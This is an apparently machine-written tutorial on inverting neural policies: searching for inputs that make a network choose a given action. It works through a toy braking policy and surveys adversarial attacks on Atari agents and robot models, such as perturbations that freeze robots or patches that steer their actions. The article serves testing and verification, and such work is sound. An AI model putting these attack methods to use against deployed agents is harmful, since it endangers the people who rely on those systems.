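# Inverting neural policies: finding the inputs that produce a chosen action

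## What it means to invert a policy

A neural policy is a trained neural network that turns an agent's observations into actions. In a self-driving car, it might take camera images and return a command to steer or brake. People usually give the network an input and see which action it returns. Inverting the policy means picking an action and searching for inputs that make the network choose it, without changing the network's weights. For example, one could search for road scenes that make the driving policy brake, then check whether a car should brake in all of them.

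Ordinary testing covers only the situations that testers include. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) point out in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody can list every interaction a self-driving agent might have with other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and the weather, even in simulation. An inversion search starts from a chosen behaviour and looks for situations that produce it, so it can find ones that nobody thought to test.

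### Policies, observations and action scores

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. For example, a car's state includes the ice under its wheels and the child behind the parked van, but its observation may include neither. The policy receives only the observation, so searching over its inputs finds observations, which may or may not arise from any real state. Papers often blur the difference because they customarily use the symbol for the state where they mean the observation.

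If the agent has a fixed list of actions, its policy works much like an image classifier. The last layer of the network gives one score per action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The agent then samples an action from those probabilities or takes the most probable one. In some agents, each score instead estimates the future reward an action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, the network outputs the quantity itself or the mean of a distribution over it. In every case, a function f maps an input x to some numbers f(x), and the agent uses those numbers to choose its action.

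### A braking policy small enough to invert by hand

Consider a policy with two inputs: the distance d to an obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and the car's speed v, from 0 to 30 metres per second. It computes one score,

s = 2v − d + 8 max(0, d − 90),

and brakes when s is positive. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, so this is a very small network of the usual kind.

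The right rule is to brake when d is below 2v, meaning the car would reach the obstacle in less than two seconds at its present speed. The training data contained only distances up to 90 metres. Over that range the last term of the score is zero, so the policy matches the right rule exactly and no training example could have revealed the extra term. Past 90 metres, each additional metre still lowers the score by 1, but the last term raises it by 8, for a net increase of 7.

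| Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Score s | Policy | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 | brake | brake |
| 50 | 20 | −10 | do not brake | do not brake |
| 90 | 30 | −30 | do not brake | do not brake |
| 98 | 20 | 6 | brake | do not brake |

### The preimage of an action

The set of all inputs that produce the target action is its preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, a framework for approximating such sets, give the definition that the verification literature commonly uses. Let C be the domain, meaning the region of inputs under consideration, and let O be the set of outputs that count as the target. The preimage is then

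{x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ O},

the set of x in C with f(x) in O. For a policy that takes the highest-scoring action, O contains every list of scores in which the target action's score is at least as high as all the others. For a policy that draws actions at random, O might be every output that gives the target a probability of 0.9 or more. For the braking policy, O is simply the positive numbers.

For distances up to 90 metres, the policy's condition for braking, s > 0, reduces to v > d/2. Since v cannot exceed 30, d must be below 60, so this part of the preimage for "brake" is a triangle with corners (d, v) at (0, 0), (0, 30) and (60, 30). Its area is ½ × 60 × 30 = 900. The car should brake in all of these cases.

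Above 90 metres the score becomes 2v + 7d − 720, which is positive when v > (720 − 7d)/2. At the top speed of 30 this is true beyond d = 94.3, and at d = 100 it is true for every speed above 10. These inputs form another triangle, with corners at (94.3, 30), (100, 30) and (100, 10) and an area of ½ × 5.71 × 20 = 57.1. The car should not brake in any of these cases, because under the right rule it brakes only within 60 metres, even at top speed.

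The domain has an area of 100 × 30 = 3,000. The policy brakes on 957.1 of these 3,000 units, or 31.9 per cent. The faulty triangle makes up 6.0 per cent of the braking inputs and 1.9 per cent of the domain. Area counts every pair of distance and speed equally, however rare the pair is on a road, so these percentages are not yet probabilities of a needless stop.

### Why the inverse is a set

A policy almost never has an inverse function that takes an action and returns the input that produced it, because many inputs lead to the same action. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, describe the forward mapping as many-to-one and the inverse as one-to-many, usually with infinitely many solutions. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed.

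Even when the score must be exact, many inputs can produce it. Below 90 metres, adding 1 m/s to the speed and 2 metres to the distance leaves 2v − d unchanged, so changing an input in this proportion gives others with the same score. In a larger network, the directions that a layer's weights map to zero form the layer's null space. *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* (Rossen, 1990) chooses the inverse that has no component in the null space. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) instead adds random vectors from each layer's null space to produce many different inputs for one output.

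*Re: Network Inversion* (DeMers, 1992), a post to a Usenet newsgroup, gives a rule of thumb for the size of the surplus: when a network has n inputs and fewer outputs, m, the solutions for one exact output normally form a finite number of surfaces of dimension n − m. The braking policy has two inputs and one output, so its solutions should form lines. The inputs with a score of exactly 10 do lie on two line segments, one from (0, 5) to (50, 30) and the other from (95.7, 30) to (100, 15). Accepting any positive score, instead of exactly 10, widens the segments into the two triangles.

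The game-playing agents in *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) take a stack of four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If each pixel can take 256 grey levels, there are about 10 to the power 67,970 possible inputs. In a game with six actions, at least one action must correspond to a sixth or more of these inputs.

A preimage can also be empty. The braking policy's score never exceeds 60 in its domain, so a search there for an input with a score of 70 will fail.

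### Why the domain must be stated

Changing C can change the answer drastically. If the domain of the braking policy stops at 90 metres, the faulty triangle disappears and the policy appears to make no errors. If the domain extends to 200 metres, the policy brakes at every speed beyond 102.9 metres, even when the car is standing still, and the faulty region grows to an area of about 3,043, more than three times that of the correct region. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a statement such as "this policy brakes only when it should" has a definite meaning only for a specified set of inputs.

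To keep the results meaningful, Lu and colleagues constrain the search to the permitted range of each input. Zhang and colleagues use a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for every input. A box describes the possible distances and speeds reasonably well, but it suits images poorly, because a box that allows every pixel any value between black and white consists almost entirely of noise. Much of the difficulty of inverting policies that work from images arises because the network accepts many inputs that its environment could not supply.

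### Where the idea came from

The earliest known work on inverting a neural network is Williams (1986), *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes how the output error would change with each weight, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Williams extended this calculation to the input units and adjusted the inputs while keeping the weights fixed. Williams demonstrated the method on a much simplified version of NETtalk, a network that converts text to speech, inverting it to try to spell words from their sounds.

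Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. Their procedure starts from some input and changes it step by step to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. They noted that the result is not unique and depends on the starting point. Linden's short history of the subject, *Re: Network Inversion* (1992), adds that inversion easily yields counterexamples near the boundary between two classes, which a person can label correctly and add to the training set.

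Control engineers of those years used the same calculation for a purpose that is easy to confuse with inverting a policy. They trained a network to predict the state that would follow from an action, then inverted it to find an action leading to the state they wanted. Inverting a policy instead starts with a given action and solves for the situation. A "model inversion attack" is different from both, because the attacker tries to recover a network's training data from its predictions (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024, *Network Inversion and Its Applications*).

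*Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveyed evolutionary methods, which can find many solutions at once, and constrained methods, which require the solution to lie in a specified set. The applications included sonar and power system security. In the same year, Lu and colleagues inverted a network that read handwritten ZIP code digits. They computed 300 inputs that the network accepted as proper digits, but a person could not recognise any of them. Inputs that a network accepts with confidence but that are meaningless to people are called fooling inputs.

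Researchers then turned from outputs to hidden units. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) chose a single hidden unit and used gradient ascent to search for the input that activates it most, holding the overall size of the input fixed. They called this activation maximisation. They let pixel values go outside the range of real images, and when they tried limiting the values on digits, the pictures were worse. To their surprise, most of their nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This is consistent with the earlier finding of many solutions, because a function can have one highest point and still exceed a threshold over a wide area. The braking policy's highest score, 60, occurs at a single input, an obstacle at distance zero approached at full speed, and looking only at that input would reveal nothing about the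 faulty triangle.

*An Atari Model Zoo* applied activation maximisation to game-playing agents, starting from random noise and changing the four input screens to excite chosen neurons. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) did the same for simulated robots. The early layers gave recognisable edge detectors, but maximising the policy's outputs produced largely uninterpretable patterns. When Rupprecht and colleagues tried plain activation maximisation on their agents, it produced fooling inputs, even with the usual corrections for making the images smoother. They then searched within a learned model of what the agent normally observes, which produced scenes a person could interpret. When they searched for scenes that would make a driving agent brake, cars and pedestrians featured prominently, but some scenes showed an empty road.

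Higher accuracy has not eliminated fooling inputs. Pattichis and colleagues inverted a modern vision network that classified 99.8 per cent of its validation digits correctly. The inputs they found looked like noise, but each scored at least 0.9 for the chosen digit.

### What people use inversion for

The most direct use of policy inversion is debugging. Rupprecht and colleagues studied an agent that plays Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for air before its oxygen runs out. They searched for screens on which the agent rated each action highly. Low oxygen should have appeared on the screens for moving up, but it also appeared on the screens for all the other actions. When they then let the agent play, it died mostly of suffocation. They could also have found the flaw in the 10,000 frames they had recorded, but reviewing a handful of generated screens was much quicker.

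Others want an explanation of a network that people can follow. *Neural network explanation using inversion* presents HYPINV, an algorithm that uses inverted inputs to extract rules in the form of flat boundaries. Two rules of this form describe the braking policy completely. Within its domain, it brakes if 2v > d or if 2v + 7d > 720. Someone who knows how braking works can see that the second rule is wrong, since it makes a more distant obstacle a stronger reason to stop.

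Verification means proving something about a whole region of inputs, usually that every input in it gives an acceptable output. Zhang and colleagues use preimages to determine what proportion of the inputs do. For example, the strip from 90 to 100 metres, where the car should never brake, has an area of 300. The policy correctly refrains from braking on 242.9 of it, or 81 per cent, so it meets a requirement of 80 per cent but not one of 90 per cent. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies the same definition of a preimage to networks that certify whether a controlled system is safe. Exact computation becomes infeasible for networks of realistic size, and most work on preimages approximates them.

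An auditor may receive a trained policy without having had any say in its training. Inversion suits this situation because it needs only the trained network and a domain, and it can find inputs that a test set leaves out. The digit network of Lu and colleagues correctly classified 78.1 and 82.9 per cent of the images in two ordinary test sets. These tests did not reveal the 300 meaningless images that the network also classified as digits, because the test images, like the training images, occupied only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

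## Choosing the question: any input, a nearby input or a wrong decision

Inversion is one of several searches that keep a network fixed and vary its input. An adversarial search starts from a given input, called the reference input, and looks for a nearby one that makes the network decide wrongly. A counterfactual search also starts from a given input, but looks for the smallest realistic change that would make the agent act differently. All these searches can run on nearly the same code, so they are easy to confuse, and someone who confuses them may report correct decisions as faults.

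### The searches as optimisation problems

Let a(x) be the action that the policy takes on input x, a* the target action, C the domain and x₀ the reference input. Let ‖x − x₀‖ be the distance between two inputs and ε the largest distance the search may move. The searches are then:

- Inversion: find any x in C with a(x) = a*.
- Untargeted adversarial search: find an x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and a(x) ≠ a(x₀), where a(x) is the wrong action.
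- Targeted adversarial search: find an x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and a(x) = a*, where a* is the wrong action.
- Counterfactual search: among realistic inputs with a(x) ≠ a(x₀), find the one with the smallest ‖x − x₀‖.

A condition such as "the action is brake" either holds or fails, so it gives a program no hint of which way to move. Programs therefore replace it with a quantity that shrinks as the output approaches the target. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that one formula yields both of the things in the title:

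minimise ‖x − x₀‖ + λ D(f(x), y),

where y is the desired output, D measures how far the network's output still is from it, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the first term, this is the procedure that Linden and Kindermann used for inversion in 1989. The word "wrong" appears in the definitions of both adversarial searches, but no term in the formula corresponds to it.

| Search | Reference input | Distance limit | Judgement of what is correct | Answers |
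|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | none | only the domain | not needed | usually many, and variety is useful |
| Adversarial, untargeted or targeted | needed | at most ε | needed | one is enough |
| Counterfactual | needed | as small as possible | not needed, but someone must decide what is realistic | one, apart from ties |

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, give an example from the game Space Invaders. An agent was about to move left and shoot, but with one enemy removed from the screen it would have moved right, which suggests that this enemy mattered to the decision. The researchers wanted to help people decide whether an agent is fit for use. In their study, altered screens like this one helped non-experts spot a flawed agent better than similar screens from the real game did.

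A counterfactual has to be the closest alternative because people read it as an explanation. Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan and would have granted it at a slightly higher salary. An input that changes both her salary and her sex would also reverse the refusal, but it would suggest that her sex played a part when it played none. Freiesleben uses a similar case to argue that alternatives that are close but not the closest make poor explanations. An attacker doesn't need the closest input and may prefer one somewhat further away, because inputs well past the point where the decision changes tend to work on other networks too.

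If ε is too small, no adversarial example exists, but a counterfactual exists whenever the policy takes a different action on at least one realistic input. Several counterfactuals may tie for closest.

### Working the braking policy

The braking policy from the previous section brakes when s = 2v − d + 8 max(0, d − 90) is positive, but it should brake only when d is below 2v. Three inputs at a speed of 28 metres per second show how the searches differ.

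At (93, 28) the score is −13 and the policy correctly does not brake. Beyond 90 metres, the score rises by 7 for each extra metre and by 2 for each extra metre per second. If a metre and a metre per second count equally, the smallest change that brings the score to zero increases distance and speed in a ratio of 7 to 2 and has length 13/√(7² + 2²) = 1.79. It ends at (94.7, 28.5), and going any further in that direction makes the policy brake. At that speed the car should brake only within 57 metres, so inputs just past this point are adversarial examples, and one exists for any ε above 1.79.

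At (58, 28) the score is −2, and again the policy rightly does not brake. Here the score falls by 1 per metre and rises by 2 per metre per second, so the shortest route to zero has length 2/√(1² + 2²) = 0.89 and ends at (57.6, 28.8). The obstacle is exactly two seconds away at that point, and just past it the policy correctly brakes. The search has therefore found a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

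A tester who counted every flip within ε = 1 as a fault would therefore report a fault near (58, 28), where the policy is right, and find none near (93, 28), where the policy goes wrong slightly beyond that distance.

The input (10, 28) has a score of 46. The obstacle is about a third of a second away, so the policy is right to brake. An inversion search for "brake" can validly return this input, but it could equally well return (98, 20), where braking is a fault, because the search does not distinguish between the two.

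The distances depend on how one measures them:

| Measure of distance | From (93, 28) to braking | From (58, 28) to braking |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.79 | 0.89 |
| Largest change to either input | 1.44 | 0.67 |
| Sum of the two changes | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Straight line, each input as a share of its range | 1.85% | 1.72% |

In the first three rows, the wrong flip is about twice as far away as the right one. When each input is measured as a share of its full range, the two are almost equally far away. The sum of changes suits explanations best because it favours changing a single input. From (58, 28), it gives the simple explanation that the policy would have braked if the car had been going just over 29 metres per second.

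A correct counterfactual can also expose a faulty decision at the reference input. At (98, 20) the policy brakes unnecessarily. The nearest input at which it stops braking is (97.2, 19.8), where not braking is correct. But the obstacle is closer there and the speed is almost the same, so a sensible rule that brakes at (98, 20) would also brake at (97.2, 19.8).

### When a flipped action is a mistake

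Most work on adversarial examples assumes that a small change to an input cannot alter the right answer, which avoids having to judge each new input. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states explicitly that it takes the correct label of an altered image to be the one people gave the original. It also stresses that adversarial examples are defined as inputs meant to cause a mistake, whether or not people can see the change.

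For the braking policy, the assumption holds around (93, 28) for any move shorter than 16.5, because the right action stays the same. Around (58, 28) it fails after a move of 0.89. The assumption is weakest where the right action changes, and a working policy has many such places.

Researchers have disagreed about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that they are formally equivalent, since both are found by changing an input as little as possible to get a different output. A review, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), says the fields are closely related but the terms are not interchangeable, because people who look for adversarial examples rarely care whether the new input is realistic or whether anyone could make the change in practice.

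Freiesleben accepts neither position. An attacker may well want realistic inputs, so a definition based on the user's aims fails. To argue against equivalence, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies an input. Deleting the last term of the braking score gives a policy of this kind. Inversion still returns the triangle of correct braking inputs, and (57.6, 28.8) is still the nearest point to (58, 28) where the action changes, but there are no adversarial examples. The argument seems decisive about definitions, but it doesn't affect the results of Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021). *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* identifies conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks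 are equivalent and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

The same formula still tends to give errors on images and sensible explanations on loan applications. Freiesleben argues that training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, with different classes far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to fall outside the training data, where the network's outputs are unreliable. A loan application has few fields, and they depend on each other in simple ways, so a small change usually leaves it plausible.

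With policies, the observation can also differ from the real state. Suppose a car is at (58, 28), but someone tampers with its sensors so that they read (57.5, 28.9), and the policy brakes. Braking is wrong for the real state, but it would be right if the readings were true, so any policy that follows the right rule would brake too. Studies of attacks normally judge the action against the real state. Someone who inverts a policy to examine what it learned has to judge the action as if the observation were true.

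### Attacks on game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues were the first to test adversarial examples on trained agents as they acted, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They used four Atari games and three training algorithms, and altered the screens the agents received but not the game itself. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the agent's score by half or more. That change is about a quarter of one grey level, so the altered and original screens become identical when stored as 8-bit images.

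Such tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. If an output is a weighted sum of the inputs, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the output raises it by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. These agents receive 28,224 pixel values, so changing each by 0.001 adds up to as much as turning 28 pixels of average weight from black to white. The braking policy has only two inputs, so the change has to exceed a metre.

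Huang and colleagues had no labels for the right action on each screen, so they assumed that the agent's preferred action was right and searched for changes to the screen that steered the agent away from it. The falling scores show that this assumption was good enough on the whole, but a score covers an entire game and does not show which of the changed actions were mistakes. Changes computed on one agent also lowered the scores of other agents trained for the same game, though by less.

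Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, chose which action the agent should take. They attacked a DQN, which estimates the future reward of each action, and forced it to copy Rainbow, a generally stronger agent. On Space Invaders, changing the observations by about 1.5 grey levels out of 255 raised the DQN's score almost to Rainbow's. A single step along the gradient was enough to stop the agent from taking its preferred action, but too crude to make it take a particular other one.

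They then computed one fixed pattern, or mask, for each action and added it to any screen on which they wanted the agent to take that action. More than 95 per cent of the agent's actions matched the chosen ones, and it again played about as well as Rainbow. The masks were visible, though close to zero over most of the screen, and the researchers thought the masks would not have changed how a person played. These attacks were highly effective by the usual test, which counts any change of action as a success for the attacker. They also made the agent better at the game, so a forced action need not be an error.

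In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin steered even an untrained network with random weights. With changes of at most 2.5 grey levels per pixel on average, it scored as well on Space Invaders as a trained DQN. They conclude that, for any screen and any action, a nearby input produces that action. Their success rate of a little over 90 per cent better supports the claim for "almost any screen".

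This is a serious problem for inversion on raw pixels. If the preimage of every action passes close to almost every screen, a search for "fire" that starts from an ordinary screen can end on one that looks the same to a person. The policy would fire on that screen, but nothing visible in it would explain why. A network with random weights behaves the same way, so finding such an input reveals little about what training taught the policy.

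The target can also be a goal that takes many moves. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) trained a second network to add small changes to the screens of agents playing Pong, without changing the agents' weights. The agents had learned to win points, but the altered screens made them aim for the middle fifth of the opponent's line instead. The method rewards the outcome of a sequence of actions without specifying each action, so it inverts the policy only indirectly.

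### Attacks on robot policies

Many recent attacks concern vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for images that would make such a model stop acting, whatever the instruction. They had full access to three models and could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. They ran the search against many wordings of instructions, then tested each image with its task's original instruction. The tests covered four sets of simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of images that froze the robot.

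| Robot model | Random noise of the same size | Search using one instruction | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0 | 20.1 | 73.3 |
| OpenVLA | 8.3 | 17.0 | 95.4 |
| π0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.8 |

The full method averages 76.2 per cent. A tester who relied on random noise would have concluded that two of the three models never freeze. Success depended heavily on the limit on the change. On SpatialVLA, almost no image worked at a limit of 1 level, while more than 95 per cent worked at 8. All of this took place in simulation.

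Freezing is an error if the robot still has a task to finish. SpatialVLA and π0 freeze by producing the marker that normally ends a sequence of actions, which is the right output once the task is done. Wang and colleagues can call the frozen robots failures because the robots had not yet carried out their instructions. The same output would be an ordinary inversion result if the image showed the carrot already picked up.

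In 2026 several groups replaced faint changes across the whole image with a visible patch somewhere in the scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) fixes a sequence of actions and looks for a patch that brings the policy's output close to that sequence, on average, over many scenes. This is very nearly inversion, with inputs limited to ordinary scenes that contain a patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes choosing what the robot does from choosing which object it mishandles, and aims to let whoever places the patch choose the object.

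Other attacks don't target a particular action and count any failed task as a success. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) looks for a patterned object that pulls the robot off its normal path until it fails. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed a patch from only the first part of a run and still lowered task success rates for the rest of it, in simulation and on real robots. Task failure is a convenient measure because nobody has to label the right movement at every moment, but it doesn't show where in the run the robot went wrong.

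### Searches without a reference input

Adversarial search without a reference input is close to inversion. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by repeatedly making random alterations and keeping the versions that an image classifier scored highest. They hoped to get recognisable pictures. For a network that read handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 per cent, they got what they called fooling images, which were abstract patterns and static that the network classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.99 per cent.

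A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was about 22 per cent, although 45 classes reached 99 per cent. Regular patterns worked far better, reaching a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds. Separate runs produced quite different images for the same class, as one would expect if each class has a large preimage.

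Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides all possible inputs among its classes, so the region for one class can be much larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it barely resembles those examples. The braking policy does something similar beyond 90 metres, where it had no training examples.

Freiesleben counts an input as misclassified only if it has a true label. An image of static has no correct digit, so fooling images like it are not adversarial examples by this definition. The network is still at fault for being confident and for having no way to answer "none of these". Nguyen and colleagues added such an answer and retrained the network with fooling images as examples of it. For photographs, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped from 88 to 12 per cent. For digits, 15 rounds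 of retraining made no difference, and evolution kept finding new images that scored 99.99 per cent.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines unrestricted adversarial examples as all inputs that have a right answer and on which the network gives a different one. Like inversion, this definition uses no reference input or ε, but like ordinary adversarial examples, it requires the network to be wrong. For the braking policy, the set is exactly the faulty triangle. Ordinary adversarial examples are the members of this set that lie within ε of a correctly handled reference input.

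To find such inputs, Song and colleagues trained a model to generate images of a chosen digit, then searched among its images for ones that a classifier labelled as something else. They tested two classifiers with mathematical guarantees that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could succeed on more than 35.0 per cent of images for the first and 5.8 per cent for the second. The generated images succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time against the first and 88.8 per cent against the second, where success meant that most of the five people who looked at an image saw the intended digit. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing images.

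When a search stays near a labelled image, the result keeps that image's label, but when a search can return any input, people have to judge every result. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) built a contest around this requirement in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Attackers could submit any image, and they won if every human judge agreed that it showed a bird and the network classified it as a bicycle with high confidence, or the reverse. The rules excluded ambiguous images and allowed the network to abstain.

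The term "unrestricted" has since acquired a narrower use, so an attack described this way may or may not start from a real input. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) again requires a reference image. It sets no limit on how much any pixel can change, but people must give the altered image the same label as the original and not notice the alteration. Six published methods were tested with 346 participants, and none produced images that met this standard. Changes made without a numerical limit are therefore not necessarily hard to see.

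Judging actions is harder than judging pictures of birds, because in many game positions several actions are equally good, and a person may need to know the game well to rule any action out. Most policies also cannot abstain, so a driving policy that receives static as input still has to do something with the brakes, and someone has to decide in advance what that should be.

### Whether adversarial search is inversion with a constraint

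The claim is mathematically correct. If the domain C contains only the inputs within ε of x₀, inverting the policy for a* is the same problem as a targeted adversarial search without the requirement that the action be wrong. An untargeted search accepts any output in which some other action outscores the original one. A counterfactual search expands the domain outwards from x₀ until it first reaches an input with a different action, which happens at the distances 1.79 and 0.89. A method built for one of these searches can therefore usually be used for the others.

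The claim leaves out whether the action is wrong. Let W be the set of inputs on which the target action is wrong. An adversarial example is an input that is in the preimage, within ε of x₀ and in W. The policy's weights determine the preimage but contain no information about W, so deciding which inputs are in W requires something outside the network, such as a traffic rule, a human judge or the outcome of the task. Within ε = 1 of (58, 28), for example, some inputs make the policy brake, but braking is not wrong on any of them.

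One can judge inputs before the search by choosing a domain that lies inside W. For example, every input that produces braking in the strip from 90 to 100 metres is a fault. Song and colleagues did something similar when they generated only images of a known digit. This saves much checking, but it works only for situations that someone has already thought to classify. The alternative is to search a wider domain and judge the results afterwards, as Rupprecht and colleagues could do when their search for braking scenes found an empty road.

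The choice of reference inputs matters just as much for finding what training missed. Suppose a tester searches within ε = 4 of every input in the braking policy's training range, which goes up to 90 metres. The search will miss the faulty triangle, whose nearest corner is 4.29 away from that range, and will find changes of action only along the line d = 2v, where the policy is right. Inversion over the full domain reaches the triangle, but braking is correct for most of the inputs that produce it, so someone still has to sort the faults from the rest.

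## Searching with gradients, in raw inputs and in a learned model of observations

A search over a whole domain needs a way to choose the next input to try. A tester who has the policy's weights can choose it by backpropagating to the inputs, a method Williams introduced in 1986. Searches that use the weights this way, called white-box searches, work well on policies with a few numerical inputs. On policies that take images, they tend to produce images that look like static, so researchers have built methods that search within a learned model of the agent's observations.

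### The algorithm step by step

1. Pick a starting input x in the domain, usually at random.
2. Compute an objective J(x), which grows as the output approaches the target action, and subtract any penalties.
3. Compute the gradient of J, the list of its rates of change with respect to each number in x. The weights stay fixed.
4. Move x a short way along the gradient: x becomes x + α∇J(x), where α is the step size.
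5. Project x back into the domain. For a box, this means resetting any number that has passed its limit to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the policy chooses the target action or the allotted steps run out.
7. Restart from another input, and keep every distinct answer.

The search can maximize the target action's score, its probability, or its margin, which is its score minus the highest score of any other action. A policy that takes the highest-scoring action chooses the target exactly when the margin is positive. Raising the target's score may not be enough, because the same change to the input may raise another action's score more.

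*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018) describes a search that maximises the probability of the chosen action. This probability also depends on the other actions, but it barely changes while the policy is far from choosing the target. Suppose the braking policy turned its score s into a probability of braking, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At 70 metres and 10 metres per second, the score is −50 and the gradient of the probability is less than a billionth of a billionth of the gradient of the score, so the input would hardly move. Maximising the logarithm of the probability solves this problem, because its gradient there is almost the same as the score's. *DEXTER* (2025), a method for image classifiers, uses the logarithm for class outputs and the plain activation for hidden units.

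Penalties discourage inputs that satisfy the objective but look wrong. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image at random before each step, so a pattern has to work on slightly altered versions of the image too. The searches in *An Atari Model Zoo* mostly just shifted the screens by a few pixels at each step, but for some images they also penalised total variation and pushed pixels to zero if they didn't contribute to the objective.

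Restarts are necessary because the objective usually has several peaks. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest one, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out. Several restarts may also climb the same peak and return near copies of one answer. To prevent this, one can search for several inputs together and reward them for being far apart:

total = Σ J(xᵢ) + μ Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

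where the second sum runs over all pairs and μ sets how much variety counts. Suhail and colleagues measure variety inside the network instead. They penalise the average cosine similarity between the features of different images in the network's last layers, and a second term pushes the features towards being at right angles to one another.

### Where searches on the braking policy end

Below 90 metres, the gradient of the braking score is −1 for distance and 2 for speed. Above 90 metres, the distance gradient is 7 and the speed gradient is still 2.

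A search for "brake" starts at (70, 10) with a step size of 1. Each step takes 1 metre off the distance and adds 2 metres per second to the speed, which raises the score by 5. After ten steps the search is at (60, 30) with a score of 0. The speed has reached its limit, so the next step changes only the distance, moving the search to (59, 30). The score is now 1, so the policy brakes. This is correct because the obstacle is just under two seconds away.

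A search from (92, 10) starts with a score of −56. One step takes it to (99, 12), where the score is −3. The next step would take the distance to 106 metres, but the projection resets it to 100, so the search arrives at (100, 14) with a score of 8. At this point the policy brakes for an obstacle more than seven seconds away.

Every other start behaves like one of these two. Below 90 metres the distance can only fall, so the search ends in the triangle of correct braking inputs. Above 90 metres it can only rise, so the search ends in the faulty triangle. Only a tenth of the domain lies above 90 metres, so 20 starts chosen uniformly at random all miss the faulty triangle with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Getting this below 1 per cent takes 44 starts. Without the gradient, 20 random inputs would all miss the faulty triangle 68 per cent of the time, because it covers only 1.9 per cent of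 the domain.

The choice of starting points matters more than their number. Searches that start from recorded training observations would never find the fault, however many were run, because none of those observations lies above 90 metres. A tester might well choose them, though, since they are realistic and easy to obtain.

The tester can also miss the fault by keeping only the highest-scoring answer. If each search continues to the top of its peak instead of stopping once the policy brakes, searches that start below 90 metres end at (0, 30) with a score of 60, and those that start above 90 metres end at (100, 30) with a score of 40. Keeping only the highest score discards the second result, which is the one that reveals the fault.

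The diversity term can find the fault even if no search starts above 90 metres. Suppose the first answer is (0, 30), and a second search starts from (80, 30) with a reward of 2 per unit of distance from that answer. The braking score pulls the distance down at a rate of 1 and the reward pushes it up at a rate of 2, so the search moves outwards, crosses 90 metres and enters the faulty triangle at 94.3. With a reward below 1 per unit, the search would return to the first answer, and in a real policy nobody knows the right weight in advance.

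The share of starts that lead to a fault is also unknown. If a tester searches from 300 independent random starts and finds no fault, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of starts lead to one. This result doesn't limit the share of situations on the road that would cause a fault.

### Why searches over pixels end in static

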